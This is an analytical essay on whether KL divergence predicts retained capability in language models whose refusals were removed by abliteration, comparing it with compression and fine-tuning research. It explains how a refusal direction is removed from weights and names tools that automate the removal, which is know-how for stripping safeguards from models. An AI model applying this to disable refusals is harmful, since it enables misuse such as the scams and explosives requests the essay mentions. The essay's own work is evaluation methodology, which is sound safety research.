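# KL divergence and other predictors of retained capability after refusal ablation

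## How refusal is edited out of a model, and how KL divergence measures the change

Abliteration is a weight edit, made without ordinary retraining, that suppresses a language model's refusals. It can also damage unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic or programming. People who make or study edited models mostly judge that damage by a single number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit. They take a small value as a sign that the model's other abilities are intact. How well the number supports that conclusion depends on how it is measured.

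A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", almost all of the probability should be on "Paris". At the start of a reply to an open-ended request, it may be spread over "Here", "Sure", "The" and many less likely tokens. To write an answer, the software around the model uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

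The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine these probabilities. Some companies keep the weights of their best models private. Others publish them, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run it without supervision and change it. Most developers train their chat models, open or closed, to refuse requests they consider harmful. After this training, each family of models tends to begin its refusals with the same few phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

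While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a "direction" is a particular pattern in those lists. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that refusal depends largely on one such direction in thirteen open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Abliteration removes the corresponding component from the model's weights, so the change is permanent. Some later variants remove more than one component.

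Hugging Face, a public host for open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The story gives examples of people seeking help with scams and explosives, and of legitimate uses such as security research and police simulating terrorist attacks.

For all of these users, a model that answers everything is useful only if its answers are good. Answer quality also matters to safety evaluators, who remove refusal to find out what a model could do for an attacker. They do this because a model that declines a task looks much like one that cannot do it. *Willing but Unable* (2026), a study of code-writing models, uses abliteration for this purpose. If the edit has made the model a worse programmer, the evaluator will understate the original model's capability and will not be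 able to tell from the refusal rate.

### Tests of retained capability

The direct way to find out is to give the original model and the edited model the same tasks, unrelated to refusal, and compare the scores. Five public tests come up repeatedly:

- **MMLU** asks multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.
- **GSM8K** consists of grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, so that one slip usually spoils the answer.
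- **HumanEval** sets 164 short programming problems and runs the model's code to see whether it works.
- **IFEval** gives 541 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required format.
- **TruthfulQA** asks questions that invite a popular falsehood. Some of its categories, such as conspiracies and stereotypes, lie close to the territory of refusal, and it is the one test on which all thirteen of the models that Arditi and colleagues edited lost accuracy.

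Such tests are slow, and their results are noisy. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, put a full evaluation of one 7-billion-parameter model at roughly four to six hours on a graphics processor. The study's standard error for a single score was about 0.4 percentage points (pp) on MMLU and 1.3 pp on GSM8K, so a change of a point or two on GSM8K is weak evidence of a real difference. A measure that requires no written answers or marking is therefore appealing.

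Probabilities can also reveal changes that test scores miss. A test score changes only when an answer goes from right to wrong or back, and a model's predictions may shift considerably before that happens. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) calls accuracy "often a blunt instrument" for this reason. The paper is defending perplexity, another measure based on token probabilities, but the point applies equally to KL divergence.

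### KL divergence at the first token

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. If P stands for the original model's next-token probabilities and Q for the edited model's, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) )

where the sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In words, it is the average drop in log-probability, from the original model to the edited one, over the tokens that the original model would have picked.

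Work on abliteration, including Young's comparison, usually measures first-token KL on 100 harmless prompts. For each prompt, the original and edited models each produce a probability distribution over the first token of the answer. The evaluator computes the KL divergence between the two distributions and averages it over the prompts. This takes one pass through each model per prompt, and neither model has to generate any text.

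Measuring KL divergence at the first token of answers to harmless prompts is reasonable but limited. The edit is supposed to change the answers to harmful prompts, whereas any change on harmless ones is a side effect. Refusals also normally show in the first token. But the harmless prompts tend to be requests of the kind Arditi and colleagues sampled, such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". A good answer to that could begin in many ways, and the choice of opening has little to do with the quality of the rest. In a mathematics problem, the first token comes before any of the working.

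Small invented cases show how the number behaves. Suppose that only two tokens are possible.

| Original model | Edited model | D(P‖Q), nats | D(Q‖P), nats | Does the most likely token change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.044 | No |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.999998, 0.000002 | 0.99 | 0.11 | No |

In the first row, the original model gives its top two tokens almost equal probability, and the edit changes which one is most likely even though the divergence is only about 0.0008 nats. In the second row, the divergence is roughly 46 times larger, at about 0.037 nats, but the most likely token stays the same.

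The effect of the first change depends on how the software picks tokens. If it samples them according to their probabilities, the two models behave nearly alike. If it always takes the most likely token, as benchmark software often does, the edited model always starts its answer with a different token from the original model's. That may be harmless ("Here" instead of "Sure"), or it may turn a right answer into a wrong one if the token is the letter of a multiple-choice option. KL divergence is the same in both cases because it doesn't account for whether a token is correct.

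In the third row, a fairly small change produces a large divergence. The original model gave the second token a probability of one in ten, and the edited model gives it two in a million. Only a tenth of the total probability has moved, and it has moved to the token that was already the most likely. The divergence is still close to 1 nat, because the logarithm in the formula grows without limit as the edited model's probability approaches zero for a token that the original model gave a substantial probability.

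KL divergence is also asymmetric. In the same row, swapping P and Q gives 0.11 nats instead of 0.99. D(P‖Q) weights the comparison by what the original model would have written, so it rises steeply when the edit suppresses something the original often did. D(Q‖P) weights it by what the edited model writes, so it rises steeply when the edited model does something new. Papers differ in which order they use. Young's comparison puts the original model first, and *Surgical Refusal Ablation* puts the edited model first. The order makes a modest difference in the second row, 0.037 against 0.044, but it can make a large one, so readers should check it before comparing values from different papers.

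Averaging also loses information. If 99 prompts show no change and one shows a divergence of 5 nats, the mean is 0.05. Five nats is a drastic change, because if the original model was practically certain of its first token, the edited model now gives that token a probability of about 0.7%. A reader who sees only the mean cannot distinguish this case from one in which all 100 prompts diverged by an unremarkable 0.05 nats. Reporting the largest value next to the mean would distinguish the two cases without further measurements.

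### What a value of 0.1 guarantees

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality turns a KL value into a statement about probabilities. *Properties of a Generalized Divergence Related to Tsallis Relative Entropy* (2018) gives it in this form:

D(P‖Q) ≥ ½ · ( Σ |P(i) − Q(i)| )²

The sum on the right adds the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities and lies between 0 and 2. Half of that sum, the total variation distance, is the largest possible difference between the probabilities the two models assign to the same set of tokens.

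At a divergence of 0.1 nats, the inequality limits the sum to √0.2, or about 0.45, and the total variation to about 0.22. So if a prompt has a first-token KL of 0.1, the two models' probabilities for any group of first tokens, such as all those that might open a refusal, differ by at most about 22 percentage points. Likewise, if the mean KL over the prompts is 0.1, the mean difference is at most about 22 points.

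At 0.1 nats, the most likely token cannot change if the original model gave it a probability more than about 45 percentage points above the runner-up's, but it may change if the lead was smaller. With only two possible tokens, the largest lead that an edit of this size can eliminate is about 0.72 to 0.28.

That guarantee is real, but it allows a change of 22 points, which is not small, and it covers only the first token on the sampled prompts. An average of 0.1 can also include a prompt with a much larger change, such as the one at 5 nats.

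Pinsker's inequality gives a weaker guarantee as KL rises. It limits total variation to 0.71 at 1 nat, and from 2 nats upward it no longer limits the change. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares it with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which is tighter above 1.594 nats but still allows a total variation of 0.93 at 2 nats. Both inequalities give only upper bounds, and the actual change may be far smaller, as in the third row of the table. A large KL can therefore accompany either a large or a small change.

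### From a filter to an objective

First-token KL entered this field as a way to filter candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues used it to exclude directions whose removal would disturb the model's ordinary behaviour. They ran each model on 32 harmless prompts with and without each candidate, averaged the divergence at the start of the answer, and rejected candidates that reached 0.1 or more. To test whether the edited models were harmed, they relied instead on benchmarks and the models' prediction loss on ordinary text. Even then, they wrote that they considered each of their metrics "flawed in various ways".

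Heretic, an open-source tool that automates abliteration, minimises the same quantity. It tries many possible edits and looks for those that produce both few refusals on harmful prompts and a low first-token KL on harmless ones. It can compute both numbers quickly enough to score every edit it tries, which would be impractical with a benchmark that takes hours.

KL divergence then acquired a third use, as a published measure of quality. Young states that values below 0.1 "indicate excellent preservation" and that values above 1.0 "suggest significant distribution shift", but cites no source for either threshold and reports no test of them. The lower threshold matches the cut-off in Arditi and colleagues' filter, for which they gave no derivation. The two studies also averaged over different numbers of prompts, 32 and 100. A single prompt at 3.2 nats is enough to raise the mean of 32 prompts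 to 0.1, but it would have to reach 10 nats to do the same among 100.

### The evidence for the thresholds

The best early evidence on the lower threshold comes from Arditi and colleagues, who published the KL value of the chosen direction for each of their thirteen models, along with test scores before and after the edit. The KL values range from 0.014 to 0.092, all below the filter's limit of 0.1. Outside TruthfulQA, the average loss was under one percentage point, and Arditi and colleagues could not distinguish the changes from noise in eleven of the thirteen models. These results support the threshold to the extent that edits that passed the filter usually did little damage.

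There is an exception, however, and the KL values don't identify it. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a KL of 0.069 and lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, falling from 48.1% to 41.8%, and 2.0 points on MMLU. The 34-billion-parameter Yi model had the same KL but gained half a point on GSM8K. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model had the highest KL, 0.092, and lost 0.3 points on GSM8K. Across the thirteen models, the Spearman correlation between KL and the change in GSM8K score, calculated from the published tables, is 0.01.

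That correlation is limited evidence, because the filter had already removed every candidate with a KL divergence above 0.1, leaving a narrow range, and most of the GSM8K changes are within the noise of the test. A relation might well appear over a wider range. But people call KL values in this narrow range excellent, and within it KL did not separate the model that lost six points from the models that lost nothing. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) applied the same limit to newer and mostly larger models and likewise concluded that first-token KL "did not bound capability loss".

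A sharp limit also implies more precision than the measurement has. One edited model in Young's 2026 study met the limit during the search but exceeded it, at 0.107, once he had rebuilt it for release. The rebuilt model is probably no worse in any way that matters.

The upper threshold has even less evidence to support it. Young's 2025 comparison, which proposed the threshold, measured first-token KL for eight models edited with Heretic. Two scored well above 1.0, at 1.605 and 1.646, but Young did not run the benchmarks on either, so the study has no data on capability above the threshold.

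The results in *Willing but Unable* suggest that a high KL value doesn't always mean lost capability. Its edited code models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, had KL values of 1.51, 1.57 and 1.39, all well within the range that supposedly signals a large shift, but the paper judged that they had kept their abilities. Their code was syntactically valid, compiled, and followed the structure of the files they had to work from.

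This is a useful counterexample, but its measurements of both capability and KL divergence have weaknesses. The study included no unit tests, and code can compile but still be wrong, so the paper claims only "structural preservation", not that the programs still worked correctly. The KL values also come from a different tool with its own set of prompts, so 1.5 there may not mean the same as 1.5 in Heretic. The paper also treats the similarity of the three KL values as consistent with preserved capability, which is hard to follow, since all three models could have changed by similar amounts and become less capable. The case still shows that a value above 1.0 does not prove a model is broken.

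On this evidence, a cut-off of 0.1 is adequate for rejecting bad edits, which was its first use, but passing it is weak evidence that an edit is good. The 1.0 figure is a guess, though it may be right.

### Why minimising KL weakens it as a check

A KL of 0.05 is weaker evidence of retained capability in a model that was tuned for low KL than in one that wasn't. If two edits harm a model's arithmetic equally, but only one also changes the first tokens of answers to harmless prompts, a search for low first-token KL will select the other edit. The reported KL will be lower even though the arithmetic is just as bad.

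Part of this problem is due to chance. If a search tries many edits on the same 100 prompts, some will score well by luck, and the best edit's score will tend to be better than it would be on other prompts. Measuring KL again on fresh prompts removes this part of the problem. The rest remains, because an edit that damages arithmetic but generally leaves first-token predictions almost unchanged will also score well on new prompts.

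Young's 2026 study suggests how much the choice of prompts can affect Heretic's other objective, the count of refusals. He compared refusal counts on the prompts used in the search with refusals on prompts held back for testing. Across 42 edited models, the two correlated fairly well, at 0.77, but the editing method that looked best on the search prompts was also the best on the held-back prompts in only 7 of 12 comparisons. The study makes no matching comparison for KL, but the same concern applies, because a mean over 100 prompts isn't obviously more reliable than a count over 100 prompts.

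In 23 of the 32 main searches in that study, the fixed KL limit of 0.1 excluded edits that produced fewer refusals. When the limit determines the selection in this way, the selected models all have a KL of 0.1 or slightly less, which varies too little to rank them. To find out which of them can still do mathematics, an evaluator needs a measure that the search did not minimise, such as test scores or a divergence computed over whole answers.

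## Compression and fine-tuning, where KL divergence tracks damage

The best evidence that KL divergence tracks damage comes from outside abliteration. Compressing a model or training it further can also unintentionally damage its abilities, and researchers have measured KL in hundreds of models altered in these ways. In compressed models, KL closely tracks how many answers change. In fine-tuned models, it predicted lost ability well in one prominent study, but later results have been mixed.

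### Flips, the changes that accuracy hides

Compression makes a model smaller or reduces the compute needed to run it. The most common method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to one of a small set of values. Another method, pruning, sets some weights to zero. The compressed model is supposed to behave like the original, so every change in its behaviour is an error.

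Developers usually checked for such errors by comparing accuracy before and after. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that this check misses most of the changes. They counted flips, meaning test questions that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An invented test of ten questions shows the difference:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
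|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 6 |
| Compressed model | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 6 |

Both models score 60%, even though two of the ten answers changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. Accuracy reflects only the net change, which is zero here.

Real models behaved similarly. Across six quantisation schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, two of the schemes flipped between 12% and 30% of answers.

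Rounding errors correct almost as many answers as they spoil. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's top two options. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model answered an MMLU question correctly, the gap averaged 76 percentage points. When it answered wrongly, the gap averaged only 43 points, so a small disturbance could more easily change the choice. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. With four options, a changed wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of becoming right if the alternatives are equally likely, so most of these gains are probably luck rather than new ability.

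The same paper reports the strongest result for KL divergence. For each question, it computes the divergence at every token of every answer option, then averages over the whole test. On MMLU, the Spearman correlation between this average and the flip rate was 0.981, so ranking the compressed models by KL divergence gave almost the same order as ranking them by flips.

KL divergence and flips track each other closely partly because both were measured on the same questions, and an MMLU answer is a single letter. Whether flips matter to users is a separate question. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of ten after the same 4-bit compression. Among the larger models, those with more flips tended to have bigger drops. However, some smaller compressed models scored above their originals, which the paper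 attributes to noise in the grading.

Dutta and colleagues linked KL to flips, not to accuracy, which hardly changed in their data. Later papers sometimes confuse the two. For example, *G²PTQ* (2026), a quantisation paper, cites them among its evidence that KL correlates strongly with task accuracy.

### KL and test scores in compressed models

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) directly tested the link between KL and accuracy, using 28 quantised versions of a general-purpose Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a model specialised for code. For each version, they averaged KL over the tokens of Wikipedia text and compared it with a combined score from tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and other skills. In the table below, a negative correlation means a higher KL went with a lower score.

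| Model | All versions | Low-KL versions | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 35 billion parameters | −0.72 | 0.00 (17 versions, KL up to 0.064) | −0.80 (11 versions) |
| Devstral, 24 billion parameters | −0.86 | −0.24 (16 versions, KL up to 0.027) | −0.94 (25 versions) |

Over the full range of compression, KL predicted quality well, but almost entirely because of heavily compressed versions that had plainly deteriorated. Among the versions closest to the original, which users would normally choose between, a lower KL did not reliably mean a better score. Thirteen other measures of the change, including perplexity and a KL computed only over answers, did no better there.

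Nikolić and colleagues chose the cut-offs for the low-KL columns so that the correlation below them would not be statistically significant, so the missing correlation is partly a result of that choice. They then repeated the analysis on versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. This is better evidence, but selecting models with similar scores also weakens any correlation, and groups of 18 and 22 models are too small to rule out a modest one. All four researchers work at ByteShape, a company whose own quantised model appears in the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

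Their explanation is convincing regardless of the cut-offs. If a test has N questions, then

new score = old score + (gains − losses) / N

where gains are wrong answers that became right and losses are right answers that became wrong. KL tracked the sum of gains and losses, with a correlation of 0.94 among the low-KL Qwen versions and 0.55 among the Devstral ones. It had little to do with the balance between them. In the ten-question example, four flips left the score at 60%, but four losses would have cut it to 20%, and KL could be the same in both cases. Once compression becomes severe, losses dominate, and KL starts to predict the score as well.

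Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) seem to disagree in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*. They report that across seven models, accuracy falls roughly in proportion to KL, even when the compressed model is close to the original. The two findings may be compatible. If the relationship is proportional, a tiny difference in KL implies a tiny difference in accuracy, which could easily be undetectable given the ordinary variation between runs of an uncompressed model. Helcig and colleagues put that variation at about 1%.

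The largest of these studies, Felicio's *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), examined 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. It counted how often the most likely next token changed, which is a finer measure than flips in test answers. The rate grew approximately with the square root of KL, because a small disturbance shifts the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, while KL grows with the square of that size. Cutting KL to a quarter therefore only about halves the number of changed tokens.

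Ranking compressed copies by KL gave the wrong order for only 0.2% of noticeably different pairs within one model and one collection of text, but for 10.8% across different models and texts. Total variation, the measure that Pinsker's inequality bounds, misordered 1.3% of those pairs. The difference arises because some texts spread uncertainty more evenly across tokens than others. In a worked mathematics answer, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so the same mean KL corresponds to fewer changed tokens than in ordinary prose. A KL of 0.05 for one model is therefore hard to compare with 0.05 for another.

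Even a perfect count of changed tokens would not show how much the changes affect accuracy. Felicio pruned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in two ways. Both pruned versions had a KL of 0.10 on GSM8K and nearly the same rate of changed tokens. One method, which removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points. The other, which also considers how active each weight's input is, raised it by 4.8 points. KL didn't separate the two even though it was measured on answers to the same test as accuracy.

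### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model on a new task, and often makes it worse at old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigate what predicts this forgetting.

The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers from another source, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different settings on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. They also ran a similar experiment with a robot-control model. For the same improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost intact, while supervised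 fine-tuning substantially reduced them.

The study's main claim is that KL accounts for this difference. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence from the original model to the tuned one using only prompts from the new task. In the language models, a curve fitted to KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71), whichever method had produced the model. This is a strong result because KL measured on one task predicted forgetting on others.

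Their more detailed evidence comes from a much smaller network that classified pictures of digits and clothes. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any digit of the right parity as a correct label, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Total variation distance explained 80%, changes in activations 52–55%, and three measures of weight change between 34% and 58%. These comparisons all come from the small network, so they don't establish that KL predicts forgetting better than the alternatives in language models.

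Shenfeld and colleagues also tried to reduce forgetting directly. For each digit picture, they calculated the set of correct labels that required the smallest KL from the original predictions, then trained the network on those labels with supervised fine-tuning. It forgot less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the training target and forgetting changed as predicted. But new labels alter more than KL, and they acknowledge that they can't explain why a shift on the new task should disrupt old knowledge.

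Later work supports the difference between training methods more strongly than it supports KL as the explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the explicit KL penalty from training usually made little difference. This is consistent with *RL's Razor*, in which reinforcement learning stayed close to the original model without one.

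*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) is a more direct challenge. It compared KL on the training data with forgetting in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On one dataset, a larger KL was associated with more forgetting in both models. On another, BioASQ, the correlation between KL and losses on IFEval was often negative. Each correlation rested on only six models, so both results are weak evidence. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports one counterexample, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old ability than a supervised one despite a larger KL.

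The size of the forgetting is also in dispute. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) repeated training set-ups from Shenfeld's and Chen's groups and had trouble reproducing the forgetting they reported from supervised fine-tuning. Changing only the learning rate and the number of examples per training step preserved much more of the old ability for a similar gain on the new task. This weakens the case for reinforcement learning more than the case for KL as a predictor of forgetting, because gentler training would probably also produce a smaller divergence.

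### Whether the results carry over to refusal edits

None of these studies tested abliteration, so applying them to it is an inference. They also took their KL values from different places than people who edit refusals do:

| Source | Change to the model | Text used for KL | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Compression | Answer options in a test | Flips in the same test |
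| Nikolić and colleagues | Compression | Wikipedia text | Scores on other tests |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Answers on the new task | Scores on old tasks |
| Common practice in abliteration | Refusal edit | First token of answers to harmless prompts | Scores on unrelated tests |

The kind of change made to the model may matter even more than the text. Quantisation rounds weights throughout the model, and Felicio found that compression generally disturbs predictions much as random noise does, pushing close decisions towards a change about as often as away from one. If damage is spread like that, almost any sample of text gives some indication of the damage elsewhere.

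A refusal edit instead removes a component chosen for its effect on one behaviour. It might barely change most predictions but strongly alter the few that depend on that component. If those few occur in the middle of mathematical work, a sample of everyday requests will miss them. The edit could also produce a large KL by changing how answers are phrased, while doing less harm than random noise would. Felicio warns that even for ordinary fine-tuning her results "must be checked, not assumed", and the same caution should apply to an edit aimed at a single behaviour.

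Some of the divergence is also intended. If the original model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and the edited model refuses it 1% of the time, the KL divergence between their answers to that request must be at least 4.5 nats, even if the edit has damaged nothing. Averaging over harmless prompts avoids most of this problem, but models sometimes refuse harmless requests or add warnings to their answers, and an edit that stops this raises KL while improving the answers.

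KL can still be useful when a model is meant to change, since the models in *RL's Razor* also had to change to learn their new tasks. The closest counterpart in abliteration would be KL measured on *harmful* prompts, where the edit is supposed to act. Among edits that remove refusals equally well, the smallest divergence on those prompts might indicate the least damage elsewhere. Evaluators normally measure KL on harmless prompts, so the study offers little direct support for the number they publish.

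*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to measure KL divergence on the tasks that the model should retain. The paper proves that the KL divergence between the old and new models, computed on the old model's answers to an old task's prompts, limits how much of that task the new model can forget. The paper describes this measurement as impractical for large-scale training, partly because developers may no longer have the old data. It is easier for someone checking an edited model, because math and coding problems are publicly available and the original model can supply the answers.

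However, the limit depends on the KL divergence of the whole answer, which is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens. If a 200-token answer has an average divergence of 0.001 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality implies that a divergence of that size at the first token alone could change the probability of any outcome by at most about 2 percentage points. The total for the answer is 0.2 nats, which allows the probability of a correct answer to change by up to about 32 points. The actual loss may be far smaller, but a low divergence at the first token cannot rule out a loss that large.

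Some compression research compares one distribution per prompt instead of using long passages. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) does this with total variation and a relative of KL, alongside accuracy. A single position can be informative when it contains the answer, as in a multiple-choice test, but the first word of a reply to an everyday request rarely contains the answer.

The finding most likely to carry over to refusal ablation is that KL becomes less useful for ranking models once all of them are close to the original. The thirteen low-KL models that Arditi and colleagues edited fit that pattern. The cut-offs don't carry over, because a KL of 0.064 averaged over Wikipedia text is a different measurement from a KL of 0.064 at the first token of an answer.

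Researchers could test the rest of the analogy with a noise control like the one in Felicio's study. They would add random noise to the original model's weights until its KL matched the edited model's, and give both models the same tests. If the noised and edited models lost similar amounts of capability across many edits, the compression results would be a reasonable guide to abliteration. If the edited models consistently lost more in, say, mathematics, a KL value that looked safe for a compressed model would be too high for an edited one.

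## Three edited models whose KL ranking disagreed with their test scores

The informal thresholds come from Young's December 2025 comparison, which also contains results that count against them. Only three of its edited models have both a first-token KL value and test scores from before and after the edit. Of these, the model with the highest KL had the smallest drop in test scores, while another lost more than a quarter of its score in grade-school mathematics.

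### What the comparison measured

Young tried four abliteration tools on sixteen chat models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some tools failed on some models, and full testing took a lot of resources, so most combinations have only partial results. KL values exist for eight models, all edited with Heretic. Two of the other tools calculate a single edit instead of searching through many as Heretic does. The models edited with those two tools have test scores but no KL values.

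KL divergence is measured at the first token, as usual. The three tests are MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scenario from a list. MMLU is also multiple choice, so only GSM8K requires the model to write out an answer.

HellaSwag scores were about as precise as MMLU scores, and GSM8K scores were noisier. If the errors are independent, the difference between two GSM8K scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a change of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is probably a little smaller because both models answered the same questions.

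| Model edited with Heretic | First-token KL, nats | GSM8K before and after | GSM8K change | MMLU change | HellaSwag change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | 44.58%, 40.11% | −4.47 pp | −0.49 pp | −0.22 pp |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | 70.89%, 52.08% | −18.81 pp | −1.56 pp | −1.54 pp |
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | 48.52%, 48.37% | −0.15 pp | −0.28 pp | +0.08 pp |

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the edits reduced the number of correct answers by 59 for DeepSeek, 248 for Yi and 2 for Mistral. The three models rank in the same order on MMLU and HellaSwag, with Mistral least affected and Yi most, although the differences between DeepSeek and Mistral on those two tests are well within the noise.

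A fourth model, Zephyr-7B, had a KL of 0.076 but has no pre-edit scores. It scored 33.4% on GSM8K after Heretic's edit and 33.2% after one of the single-pass edits. Young takes this as a sign that its capability was stable, but two equally damaging edits would also produce similar scores.

DeepSeek's KL is the lowest of all eight and well under the threshold of 0.1. Young credits the model with "excellent capability preservation", but it lost a tenth of its correct answers on GSM8K, which counts as moderate on his own scale for test scores. The loss is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real. Even if it isn't, the scores don't support "excellent", which seems to be based on the KL value alone.

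### How much three models can show

Three models can be ranked in six ways, so if KL had nothing to do with mathematical ability, the two rankings would disagree five times in six. A disagreement is therefore likely if KL is useless, but it could also happen if KL is a fairly good predictor with some noise.

A different set of 100 prompts might also reverse the KL ranking of Yi and Mistral. Their values, 0.248 and 0.317, are fairly close, and Young gives no margin of error for either. Reversing them would change the Spearman correlation between KL and GSM8K loss from −0.5 to +0.5.

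Whichever of Yi and Mistral has the higher KL, their values are similar, yet Yi lost 18.7 points more than Mistral, a difference of about seven standard errors. The KL values alone gave no reason to expect such a gap. The comparison between DeepSeek and Mistral is weaker evidence. Mistral's KL is seven times as high as DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's extra loss of 4.3 points is only about 1.6 standard errors.

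Each edited model comes from a single run of a partly random search. When Young repeated ten such searches with a different random seed for his 2026 study, the share of harmful prompts that the edited model refused changed significantly in every case. Capability may well vary between runs too, so one damaged edit of Yi does not show that abliteration always damages it. But such variation would not make KL a better predictor of capability. If a second search on Yi produced an edit with a KL of 0.25 and no loss on GSM8K, two versions of the same model would have the same KL and very different abilities.

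Young tested copies of the models compressed to 8 bits per weight to save memory, whereas Heretic edited the models uncompressed. The KL values therefore probably describe slightly different versions of the models from the ones tested. Dutta and colleagues showed that compression alone can flip many GSM8K answers. Compression alone can't fully explain Yi's result, because the original and the two versions edited with the single-pass tools were tested in the same 8-bit format and scored 70.9%, 72.4% and 70.5%. However, the rounding could still have interacted badly with Heretic's edit.

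### The missing KL values and the missing test scores

Young concludes that the single-pass tools preserved capability better. Across the three models, GSM8K scores fell by an average of 0.13 points with one single-pass tool, 0.28 with the other, and 7.81 with Heretic. Yi alone accounts for 80% of Heretic's average drop. Young doesn't report how many refusals the single-pass tools left in these models, so they may have done less damage partly because they changed the models less.

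The tools cannot be compared on KL either, because Young reports it only for Heretic, which he says produced the lowest KL observed. The missing values would have been among the most informative in the study. If the single-pass edit that left Yi at 72.4% had a KL of 0.5, that would be strong evidence against KL as a guide to capability. If its KL were 0.02, KL would have correctly ranked the two edits to that model.

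Measuring KL for all three tools would have given nine data points instead of three and, more importantly, three versions of each model to compare. Comparing versions of one model avoids the differences between models that Felicio found to disrupt KL rankings of compressed copies. It is also closer to the decision users face, since they usually want to know which edit of a given model to trust. Mistral hardly changed with any of the three tools, which suggests it may be a robust model. If so, its good scores are little help in interpreting a KL of 0.317 in another model.

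The missing test scores matter most at the top of the range, where KL should be the clearest sign of lost capability. The two untested models with KL above 1.6 are a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and a 12-billion-parameter StableLM. High KL may have correctly indicated lost capability in these models, as it did in heavily compressed ones, but that wouldn't help anyone distinguish Yi from Mistral.

### What the correlation with refusals means

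The strongest statistical result in the paper that involves KL is a Pearson correlation of 0.87, across the eight models, between KL and the number of refusals remaining after the edit. KL may measure something important about an edit, but this correlation doesn't show that it measures capability, because neither variable is a test of what the model can do.

The models with the highest KL also had the most refusals left. Young describes this correlation as consistent with a trade-off between removing refusals and disturbing the model, but a trade-off would normally produce the opposite sign, because the edits that removed more refusals would have the higher KL. A better description is that some models are hard to edit, and the search did badly on both objectives for those models. A trade-off may still exist within each model, where a stronger edit removes more refusals at a higher KL, but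 we can't see it from one selected edit per model.

The correlation also depends heavily on the two models above 1.6. Without them, it falls to about 0.31, which is far too weak to distinguish from chance with only six models. The Spearman correlation for all eight, which is less sensitive to extreme values, is about 0.67.

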